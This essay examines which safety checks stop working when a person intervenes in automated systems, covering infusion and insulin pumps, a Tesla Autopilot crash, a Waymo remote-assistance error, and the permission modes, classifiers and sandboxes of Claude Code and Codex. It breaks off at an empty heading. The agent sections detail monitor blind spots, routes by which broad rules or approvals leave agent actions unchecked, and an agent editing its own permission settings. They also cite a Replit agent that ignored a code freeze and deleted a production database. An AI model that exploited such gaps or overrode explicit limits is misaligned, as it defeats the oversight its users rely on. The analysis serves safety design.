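People also learn to dismiss alerts that appear often, as happens when users approve the actions of AI agents. Staff in the newborn unit overrode 79 percent of warnings about the soft maximum. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75 percent of the unit's alerts. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of warnings about a dose that the doctors intended may well see basic mode as a way to stop them.

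The pump's design matters too. Some pumps present basic mode and the library as equal options, or start in basic mode. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to use pumps that open directly in the library and make it obvious when an infusion is running outside it. Hall and colleagues cite research that found that defaulting users into the library helps ensure they use the safety features. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance* (2018), a study of 44 hospitals, found that library use varied with the type of pump. That is only a correlation, but the starting screen probably affects which mode a nurse in a hurry uses.

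Hospitals are under limited pressure to ensure that staff use the dose checks. The Joint Commission calls this expected practice, but its accreditation standards do not require it.

### Programming the pump from the patient's record

Hospitals can avoid much of this typing by connecting their pumps to the electronic patient record. The record sends the drug, concentration, dose, rate and patient's weight to the pump, and the nurse reviews them and starts the infusion. This works only if the order matches an entry in the library, so the connection automatically engages the dose checks, HealthLeaders reports. The nurse no longer has to choose the protected mode.

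The safety organisation ECRI estimated in a 2013 study, cited by the Joint Commission, that dose checks alone could have prevented 28 percent of infusion errors, while a connection to the record could have prevented 75 percent of the reported problems. The difference makes sense because a dose can be within the drug's limits and still be wrong for the patient.

Results from working hospitals are more modest. Skog, Rafie and colleagues found 16 percent fewer administration errors after hospitals connected their pumps, according to IVTEAM's summary, *smart iv pumps and dose error reduction*. Manual programming accounted for 115 errors and automatic programming for 34; for high-risk drugs, the figures were 21 and 4. These are raw counts, so the gap partly depends on how many infusions staff programmed each way.

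Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) report in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* that US hospitals have implemented the technology poorly. Even where it works, nurses must go back to typing in doses when the network fails, and by then they are out of practice. The Joint Commission tells hospitals to prepare procedures for such downtime. A pump that defaults to its drug library would also help, because it can check a dose without a network.

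### The death at Vanderbilt

An override on another hospital machine, the automated dispensing cabinet, played a part in a death that led to a criminal trial. Many wards keep drugs in these cabinets, which unlock a drawer when a nurse selects a medicine on the screen. Normally the nurse can select only drugs on that patient's profile, after a pharmacist has reviewed the orders. An override opens a much longer list so that staff can get a drug urgently without waiting for the review.

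In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was anxious about a scan, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. The nurse RaDonda Vaught searched for "VE" in a drug cabinet but did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to override and typed "VE" again, and vecuronium came up, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it and left. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day.

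Vaught wanted the override only to get past a delay over one sedative, but it also removed the filter that hid paralysing drugs when the patient did not need them. The same two letters that had produced no match without the override then brought up a lethal drug.

Prosecutors blamed the nurse, Vaught, because in their view the override removed one check and she skipped several others that were still available. Vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid, and the vecuronium vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught did not check the label against the order or stay to watch the patient. She admitted her mistake from the start. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

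Her defenders blamed the hospital's system. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, while the hospital dealt with delays between its new records system and the cabinets. The imaging area had no barcode reader to check the vial against the order. Federal inspectors found failings serious enough to threaten the hospital's Medicare payments. Prosecutors charged only the nurse, but the state's lead investigator testified at her trial that Vanderbilt bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

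The case for blaming Vaught is stronger than the case for blaming the Asiana pilots, because she was holding a vial with a plain warning on it. But punishing one nurse does not change how the rest of the ward uses the override. If staff use it even for bags of fluids, they stop seeing it as a sign of an emergency, and pharmacist review becomes optional for everyone on the ward.

ISMP later urged hospitals to require staff to type at least five letters of a drug's name when searching a cabinet. The first five letters of "Versed" do not match vecuronium, so this safeguard works whether or not a nurse uses the override. It adds only about a second to the search in a real emergency.

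### When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

People with diabetes who use automated insulin delivery face a similar change of mode at home. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, coma or death, so the software's ability to cut delivery is an important safeguard.

The MiniMed 780G insulin pump has an automatic mode called SmartGuard. According to MiniMed's guide for school nurses, SmartGuard adjusts the background dose, or basal insulin, every five minutes and can add a correction dose when glucose is high. When SmartGuard is not active, the pump runs in Manual mode and delivers basal insulin at rates the user programmed in advance.

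A user who leaves SmartGuard can still have some protection against low glucose. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* describes a separate function for Manual mode, Predictive Low Glucose technology, which stops the insulin when the sensor reading is approaching or below a threshold. Its two features, Suspend on low and Suspend before low, have their own settings. A user who relies on SmartGuard every day may have little reason to look at these settings until SmartGuard stops. The pump also has a maximum basal rate and a maximum bolus (a single larger dose, usually for a meal), which cap what the user can program by hand.

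| | SmartGuard | Manual mode with sensor | Manual mode without sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal insulin | Adjusts every five minutes | Follows preset rates | Follows preset rates |
| Automatic correction doses | Available | None | None |
| Response to low glucose | Software cuts delivery | Pump stops delivery if the user has turned on a suspend feature | None |

The last column matters because losing sensor readings is a common reason for leaving SmartGuard. According to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*, the automatic mode may stop when the user turns it off or has suspended all insulin for four hours. It may also stop when the user turns off the sensor, when the sensor's transmitter disconnects, or when the pump has not used sensor readings to set doses for four hours. Predictive Low Glucose technology needs the same readings, so someone whose sensor has failed loses this backup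 along with SmartGuard, while a person who chooses Manual mode can keep it.

How the sensor's readings may be used can also depend on the mode. The software may act on them, but in the edition of the manual for the Simplera Sync sensor, Medtronic tells users in Manual mode not to base treatment changes directly on them and to use a blood glucose meter instead. The newer general edition applies this restriction only to people under 18.

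The Omnipod 5, another widely used pump, always pauses insulin during automated delivery when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, according to Omnipod's caregiver guide. In Manual Mode it follows the basal programme that the user has set. Switching to Manual Mode is sometimes safer, however. Omnipod's user guide tells users to do so if they think the sensor is wrong, because a falsely high reading can make the pump deliver a dangerous amount of insulin. A safeguard that kept acting on a faulty sensor in every mode would also be dangerous.

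Going back to automatic mode also has risks. If the user injects insulin with a syringe or pen, the 780G does not include it in its estimate of the insulin still active in the body, so the software may give too much even when it is working perfectly. Medtronic warns that using SmartGuard too soon after such an injection can lead to an overdose, and tells users to ask a health professional how long to wait.

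### What the FDA asks of closed-loop devices

Insulin systems of this kind are closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust a treatment in response. Others control anaesthesia, breathing support or blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, gives non-binding advice on closed-loop devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Manufacturers may use other approaches that meet the law.

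The FDA wants users to be able to see which mode a device is in and when the mode changes, to reduce mode confusion. Manufacturers should define the conditions for entering and leaving each automatic mode and show them to the user. When an automatic mode ends, the device should give the user what they need to manage the patient safely.

A device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops its normal operation. In the FDA's example, a sensor comes loose while a device is giving a drug. The device alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate, without feedback from the patient. It should also report how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the history of the patient's vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Nothing should impede the user from safely taking over, and the design should allow for the time a person needs to react.

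That history is useful because automation can hide a patient's decline. A device that keeps increasing a drug's dose to hold blood pressure steady may keep an alarm from sounding as the patient gets worse. A nurse who takes over and sees only a normal blood pressure could badly misjudge how much support the patient needs.

The FDA recommends that, when automatic control resumes, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its safety limits account for those doses. This addresses the problem of insulin injected by syringe, provided the user answers accurately. The agency also suggests logging mode switches and clinicians' interventions, which would give investigators a record closer to that of an aircraft's flight recorder.

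Manufacturers should test whether users understand how the device enters and leaves its modes and what they must do during the change. If the instructions rely on a person to notice danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The FDA adds that simulations may not be enough, since some errors with automation appear only in real use.

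Most of this advice on mode changes concerns what the person needs to know. It would do less for a nurse who chooses basic mode knowing that the dose checks are off. By contrast, some rules for other machines require a replacement protection in manual mode. The FDA does suggest that manufacturers consider limits on drug delivery, such as a maximum rate or a maximum total over time. Such a limit would still apply to a rate typed in by hand only if engineers built it into the pump rather than the control algorithm.

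## What stops protecting a car when the driver or a remote helper intervenes?

A driver who presses the accelerator while cruise control is on takes over the speed but may leave the steering to the car, often without thinking of this as intervening. A fatal crash in Florida in 2019 began this way, and the resulting lawsuit produced a detailed public account of which of the car's functions stayed on and which stopped.

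### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph away from highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, is the most careful account of what followed, and it separates the facts both sides accepted from those they disputed. When a driver overrides the cruise control for six seconds, a dashboard message warns that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this message about 66 seconds before the impact, long enough to travel more than a mile at 62 mph.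 The message was clearer than the word HOLD in the cockpit of Asiana 214 because it named the function the driver had lost, though drivers may not notice such messages.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed an alert. McGee hit the brakes 0.55 seconds before the impact, when he was about 50 feet away, according to The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025).

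WYSU (2025) reports that the car struck the Tahoe at more than 50 mph and pushed it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee told the police that he had looked down for his phone and run the stop sign.

### Which functions were still on

| Function | With McGee's foot on the accelerator | Did the two sides agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph speed limit | Overridden | Yes |
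| Braking by cruise control | Unavailable, according to the dashboard message | They agreed on the message but disputed how far Autopilot still controlled the speed |
| Autosteer | Kept steering until Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact | Yes |
| Forward collision warning | Gave no warning | Yes, but they disputed why |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not brake | They disputed whether the override had disabled it |

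Both sides accepted that the car kept steering while McGee accelerated, as Tesla had designed it to do. Autopilot stayed engaged as long as the driver pressed the accelerator no more than 20 percent of the way, and McGee never pressed it further.

Nobody has established that the override suppressed the emergency braking, and there is good reason to doubt that it changed the outcome. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*, the plaintiffs played a deposition at the trial in which a Tesla representative admitted that in 2019 the emergency braking would not activate in a T-intersection collision. If so, it would not have stopped the car regardless of where McGee had his foot. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also attributed the lack of emergency braking mainly to other factors, such as the Tahoe's orientation, the lighting and the car's speed. The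 missing collision warning fits this explanation too, since a warning does not interfere with the driver's use of the pedals and there is less reason to suppress it during an override.

The override certainly removed the speed limit. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet. A car covers that distance in about 15 seconds at 45 mph and 11 seconds at 62 mph, and it carries almost twice the energy at the higher speed. The cruise control could not have stopped for the sign at either speed, but the override gave McGee less time to look up and made any crash worse.

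Autosteer probably mattered too, because it kept the car in its lane while McGee looked at the floor. Moore argued that without Autopilot McGee would have had to pay more attention to the road. But Moore conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Turning off the steering along with the cruise control would not clearly have been safer, because a driver who is already looking down could leave the road within a few seconds. The car would have to get the driver's attention first.

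### The verdict and the argument over the override

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee settled with them separately and that Tesla turned down their $60 million settlement offer. In August 2025 a jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

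Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the system, so its failure to warn or brake could not have caused the crash. It also said its cruise control was never designed to prevent a collision of this kind. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, pressed a witness to agree that the alert 1.65 seconds before impact gave McGee enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 62 mph, the car was then about 150 feet away, and hard braking from that speed takes roughly 140 feet on a dry road. A driver who needed even half a second to react could have slowed the car but not stopped it in time.

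The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot was still controlling the car's movement even with McGee's foot on the accelerator, and that it had detected the obstacles, so it should have warned him or braked. Bloom let the jury decide. Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He also accepted that he was responsible for noticing the stop sign.

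The jury heard about more than the override. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

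Only the third has much to do with the pedal. The other two concern whether McGee should have been able to use Autopilot on that road and while inattentive. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on there. Autopilot had also locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car, and he often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. So the verdict does not settle whether pressing the accelerator disabled the emergency braking.

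The Chamber's brief goes too far in saying that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, since both sides had accepted that Autopilot was still partly engaged. The brief is more persuasive on what drivers expect, because someone pressing the accelerator does not usually expect the car to take back control. It also points out that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more false alarms, and a car that brakes for nothing can be hit from behind. These are reasonable objections to automatic braking, but they are weaker against a collision warning, which leaves the driver in control.

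Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek reports that Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla's appeal on 9 July 2026. The Foundation objects to the punitive damages. The appeals court could overturn the verdict or reduce the award.

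### What the rules say about a driver's override

Drivers sometimes need to override automatic emergency braking, because they are about to steer around the obstacle or because the system is reacting to something harmless. UN Regulation 152, which came into force in January 2020 and applies in Europe, Japan and many other places, therefore requires carmakers to let the driver interrupt the braking. The driver can do this with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as operating the turn signal or pushing the accelerator to the floor (a "kick-down"). Carmakers choose which actions interrupt the braking and must list them when they apply for approval.

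The regulation has separate rules for turning the system off in advance. If a car has a switch for this, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, a warning light must stay on while the system is off, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts. The European Union has required emergency braking for vehicles ahead in all new cars since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

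McGee's use of the accelerator would not fit the UN's idea of an override well. He had been pressing the pedal lightly for about a minute before there was any emergency, and he did not know about the emergency when it came. A kick-down is better evidence of intent, but drivers also floor the accelerator by mistake when they mean to brake. Another Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, but the pedal's position does not show whether the driver meant to press it.

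In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, created Standard 127 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard requires new cars to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to about 90 mph and for pedestrians up to about 45 mph. In the tests, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, the speed McGee was doing. But the test car approaches the other vehicle from behind in the same lane, whereas the Tahoe was parked beyond the end of the road.

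The tests also provide little information about overrides. The test driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning, so a car can pass without anyone checking what its brakes would do if the driver kept pressing the pedal, as McGee did.

US carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the federal standard on automatic emergency braking, and small manufacturers have another year, according to the Federal Register. The standard was still in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). But the deadline may change. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left carmakers unsure when the rule will take effect and in what form.

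A car can also lose its emergency braking when a computer takes over. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had set up the car, a Volvo, to turn off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving.

### A wrong answer from a remote helper

Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel, but people can still intervene from a distance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, and the car still does the driving. This can be useful. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

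On the morning of 12 January 2026, a remote agent's mistake led another Waymo car to pass a school bus illegally in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

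While the Waymo car waited, three cars passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

In this partial takeover, the agent made a single judgment at the car's request. The car correctly stayed where it was while it waited for an answer, but that protection ended when the agent replied. The software apparently treated the reply as sufficient.

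The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No" or determined the probable cause. The agent's mistake is part of a larger problem with Waymo's cars and school buses. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses, according to School Bus Fleet. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB's preliminary account describes a remote agent's role in only one of the violations, so it does not show how often remote helpers contribute to them.

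Better training for remote agents might prevent some wrong answers, but the software could also have checked this one against the car's own sensor data. The signals the agent had been asked about were still there when the car began to move, so the software could have kept the car stopped and sent the question again.

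## Which safeguards of today's AI agents change when a person steps in?

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are coding agents that edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Both companies document which checks apply in each mode, so a reader can trace how a person's intervention changes those checks.

Like the invented file-server agent, Claude Code loses a check when the user switches from automatic to manual mode. An action classifier reviews its commands in automatic mode but not in manual mode. Unlike the file-server software, Claude Code then asks the user about most actions. Whether any action goes unchecked depends on the rules the user has set up.

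### Claude Code's six modes

The table compares the permission modes as described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in the edition that covers versions up to 2.1.261. Critical folders include the user's home directory and the root of the disk.

| Mode | What runs without any check | What checks other actions | What checks the deletion of a critical folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user | The user |
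| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user | The user |
| Plan | Reading | The classifier, or the user where auto mode is unavailable; edits wait for an approved plan | The classifier or the user |
| Auto | Reading, plus edits in the project folder | The classifier | The classifier |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus whatever the user's rules allow | Nobody: the software refuses them | Nobody: the software refuses it |
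| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | The user, for a short list of exceptions | The user |

On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, sessions normally start in auto mode, so the classifier is the usual safeguard. When these customers step in, they often leave auto mode and lose that safeguard. Enterprise customers start in Manual mode.

Users, projects and administrators can add rules on top of the modes. An allow rule approves certain actions in advance, an ask rule forces a prompt before them, and a deny rule blocks them. Deny rules work in every mode, including bypass. Sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, have extra protection. Depending on the mode, Claude Code asks the user about a change to one of these files, sends the change to the classifier or refuses it, but in bypass mode the change goes through.

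### Leaving auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's rules: an action that matches an allow rule usually runs immediately, and one that matches a deny rule is blocked. It then allows reading and ordinary edits in the project folder, and sends everything else to the classifier.

This order would make broad allow rules dangerous. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" would let the agent do nearly anything a Python program can do, such as delete files or send data over the internet, without a check by the classifier. Claude Code therefore suspends these rules when the user enters auto mode, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows only the project's test command. When the user leaves auto mode, the classifier stops running and the broad rules apply again.

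Suppose an analyst added the Python rule earlier to reduce prompts in Manual mode. She also has a deny rule that stops the agent from pushing code to the team's shared repository. The agent is tidying a customer database in auto mode and gets one configuration file wrong. She presses Shift+Tab, which switches the session to Manual, fixes the file and tells the agent to carry on.

| The agent's next action | In auto mode | In Manual, after she steps in |
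|---|---|---|
| Run a Python script that deletes old records | The classifier reviews it | It runs with no check |
| Upload a file to an unfamiliar server with a different command | The classifier reviews it | Claude Code asks her |
| Edit a file in the project folder | It runs with no check | Claude Code asks her |
| Delete her home directory with the standard delete command | The classifier reviews it | Claude Code asks her |
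| Push code to the shared repository | The deny rule blocks it | The deny rule blocks it |

Manual mode is stricter about edits, so the analyst would immediately start seeing prompts, which might well convince her that she is now seeing every action. Anthropic recommends Manual for people who want to review every action themselves, but with her old rule back in force, the Python commands run without review by her or the classifier. The deny rule still works, but it covers only what someone named in advance.

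How much protection she loses depends on the script. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting from cloud storage, changing live systems, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It bases its decision on the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions other than reading and searching. It does not receive the contents of files the agent has read. It could therefore take the deletion script's code into account if the agent wrote it during the session, but might have little more than the script's name if a colleague wrote it last year. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

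There is a reasonable case for restoring the rules, because the analyst wrote hers for Manual mode and would be annoyed if switching to auto mode once erased it. But she wrote it months ago, and it takes effect again while she is thinking about a configuration file. The status bar changes to "manual mode on", which is accurate but, like HOLD on the Boeing 777, doesn't show what else has changed.

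Returning to auto mode takes more effort than leaving it. From Manual, the user must press Shift+Tab three times, passing through accept edits and plan. If the session started with bypass mode available, it takes four presses, and bypass comes immediately before auto. A user who then stops one press short hands the work back to the agent in bypass mode, which has the fewest checks.

An administrator can also end auto mode. Since version 2.1.251, switching it off centrally can remove it from sessions already running, and the user gets a short notice. If the suspended rules then return, as they do when users leave auto mode themselves, a company that switched auto mode off out of caution would loosen the checks on some commands.

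Anthropic also corrected its list of the rules that auto mode suspends. Until version 2.1.236, the list omitted rules for a tool called Monitor, which runs commands in the same shell as ordinary commands. If a user had a rule allowing every use of Monitor, the tool's commands therefore skipped the classifier even in auto mode.

Claude Code handles a check more cautiously while it is still in progress. When the user changes modes while the classifier is reviewing a command, the software discards the verdict if the classifier would not have reviewed that command in the new mode. It asks the user instead, or refuses the command in don't-ask mode. A mode change also clears stored verdicts about which network addresses sandboxed commands may contact.

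### Limits that exist only in the conversation

In auto mode, when a user gives an instruction such as "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it. The agent cannot lift it by deciding for itself that some condition has been met.

Claude Code's classifier rereads these instructions in the conversation at every check instead of storing them as rules. A limit can therefore disappear when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

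Switching to Manual has a similar effect, because the classifier no longer enforces the limit. If the analyst had told the agent to leave this year's records alone, the agent would still have her message and might well obey it. She would also get a prompt, and so a chance to object, before most commands, but a Python command would run without one, leaving only the agent's obedience to protect the records.

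Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how a coding agent from the company Replit disobeyed an explicit freeze on changes in July 2025 and deleted a founder's production database. They argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, but has no choice about a real boundary.

### Approvals that also change the mode

In plan mode the agent researches a task and proposes what to do, and its edits normally stay blocked until the user approves. When approving, the user also chooses the next mode. One option starts auto mode, and another keeps a prompt for every edit. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, the auto mode option instead reads "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session".

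That wording is clear, since it gives the mode's name in capitals and states the consequence. But the user is deciding whether the plan they just read is any good, and the keypress that accepts the plan also determines how closely anyone will check the work, including steps that were not in the plan.

Since version 2.1.247, some prompts for a single shell command have offered a similar option, which approves the command and switches to auto mode. The switch adds the classifier but also ends the prompts for later edits in the project folder.

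Plan mode also protects less when bypass mode is available in a session, even if the user has never switched to it. In such a session, Claude Code does not enforce the block on edits. The agent still has instructions not to edit while planning, but if it tries, the edit usually runs without a prompt. Claude Code shows "plan mode on" in either case, so a user who made bypass available in case it was useful later could reasonably believe that plan mode still prevents edits.

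### A remote display with the wrong mode

Claude Code's Remote Control feature lets a user follow and steer a session on their own computer from a phone or web browser. Before version 2.1.202, some of these sessions did not report their mode, so the app could show the wrong one. Anthropic says only the label was wrong. Claude Code still generated prompts according to the real mode, and they appeared on the phone.

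That made the fault much less serious than the outdated mode display on Aeroflot 593, where the protection itself was gone. The fault could still mislead someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an hour. A user whose phone showed Manual would expect the agent to ask before doing anything important, and if it didn't ask, would assume it had done nothing important.

By design, a session never reports bypass mode to the phone app, so if someone switches to it at the computer, the phone keeps showing the previous mode. Few prompts appear in bypass mode, so the user is unlikely to notice the mismatch.

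### Leaving the sandbox with permission

A sandbox limits the files, networks and programs that an agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes sandboxes from permission modes, which determine whether an action runs. In principle, a sandbox should work the same whoever is in control, because it does not depend on anyone judging the command.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox mostly works this way once the user has turned it on. The operating system enforces the limits on shell commands and every program they start. By default, these commands and programs can change files only in the project folder and contact only approved internet domains. The sandbox does not cover the agent's file-editing tools or any outside tool servers it uses, but running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine would enclose them too.

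A person's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, when the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may propose rerunning it outside, and that request goes through the ordinary permission process.

Suppose the agent is installing a software package and the sandbox blocks an address that the installer needs. The user wants the package, so they approve a second attempt outside the sandbox. This lets the installer contact any other address too, and change files well beyond the project folder. If the package contains hidden malicious code, the sandbox no longer limits the damage, and the user can't easily spot the code from the approval prompt.

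When a sandboxed command in Claude Code tries to reach a new domain, the user can allow only that domain, once or permanently, and leave the other limits in place. Users can also stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, either in their settings or, as Anthropic explains in a newer edition, for a single session. The newer edition also confirms that if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

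### How Codex separates the two controls

Codex has one setting for the sandbox and another for approvals. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists common combinations, including these:

| Sandbox setting | Approval setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write in the workspace | Ask on request | Works freely in the project folder; asks before editing outside it or using the network |
| Write in the workspace | Ask for untrusted commands | Edits freely in the folder; asks before commands outside a trusted set |
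| Read only | Never ask | Can only read files |
| Full access | Never ask | No sandbox and no prompts |

A Codex user who is tired of approval prompts can turn them off and keep the sandbox, and Codex then has to work within the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's prompts and sandbox can also work independently, but its users must turn the sandbox on. Codex applies one automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

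Despite the separation, a person can still let Codex take an action outside the sandbox by approving it when Codex asks. Rules can also approve in advance every command that begins with certain words. In its account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) gives examples of commands that only look up information, such as viewing proposed code changes.

Codex can also send these requests to a second AI agent, the reviewer, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes who answers the request but not the sandbox. The reviewer sees only actions that need approval, so it never examines harmful edits inside the project folder. OpenAI also warns that broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard. Claude Code suspends the same sort of rule in auto mode.

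Claude Code and Codex respond differently when their automatic checkers keep blocking actions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user, and approving the action resumes auto mode. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three blocked actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's approach lets the work continue, but it leaves the decision to a person just when the automatic checker has repeatedly blocked the agent.

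### How much one approval covers

According to Anthropic, when a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code, the approval is permanent for that command in that project folder, but the same answer for file edits lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic adds in a newer edition that Claude Code offers these longer approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only the single action.

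| What the user approves | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: "don't ask again" for a shell command | That command in that project folder | Permanently |
| Claude Code: edits to the agent's own settings, for the session | Later changes in its settings folder | Until the session ends |
| Claude Code: a plan, with auto mode | Every later action, subject to auto mode's checks | Until the mode changes |
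| Codex: a single action | That action | Once |
| Codex: a type of action | Every action of that type | Until the session ends |
| Codex: an action the reviewer refused | That exact action | One further attempt, which the reviewer checks again |

The approval that lets an agent edit its own settings folder needs particular care, because that folder can contain permission rules. A user might grant it so the agent can change a harmless preference. The agent could then make further changes there, including to the rules, without another prompt.

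When Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve one more attempt at exactly the same action. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can refuse again if OpenAI's or the company's policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal. Claude Code lets the user retry a blocked action with a manual approval. Both designs let the user get past a mistaken refusal, but Codex keeps the automatic check in place during the retry.

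### Taking over a browser

When a user takes over a browser agent to enter a password, privacy and safety conflict. The user does not want the agent, or any software that monitors it, to record the password. But a monitor that records nothing cannot detect what else the user did on the page.

Feng and colleagues report that ChatGPT agent, like Operator, stops taking regular screenshots in watch mode. A safety monitor that relied on those screenshots would also lose its view of the page. The agent is still doing the work in watch mode, so this does not show what either product records when a person takes over fully.

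Claude Code shows how a monitor might miss what a person does. Its classifier also reviews the agent's actions in the Chrome browser, where by default it blocks ones that could send page content or login details to another site. But it works from the user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's own actions. These don't include the user's own clicks or typing on a web page, so the classifier would miss them unless the user mentioned them.

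The risk comes when the user returns control to the agent. A user might take over to log in to their bank, switch to a different account, and then hand control back. The agent can now move money, which it could not do before, and it may still be working from an earlier view of the page. Feng and colleagues treat how an agent can safely continue after a takeover as an open design question.

Claude Code partly solves this problem for files. Before a command that would discard unsaved work in a project, the software checks for changes not yet committed to the version history and passes the result to the classifier. This check includes edits the user made by hand, even a minute earlier. Websites seldom provide a comparable list of changes.

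Codex requires approval before its browser tool opens a new website. The reviewer can give this approval, but Codex still asks the user to approve each of the other apps it operates on the computer. These checks depend on which site or app the agent is about to use, so they would not, by themselves, detect that a user had logged in or switched accounts on a site the agent was already using.

### The Kiro incident at Amazon

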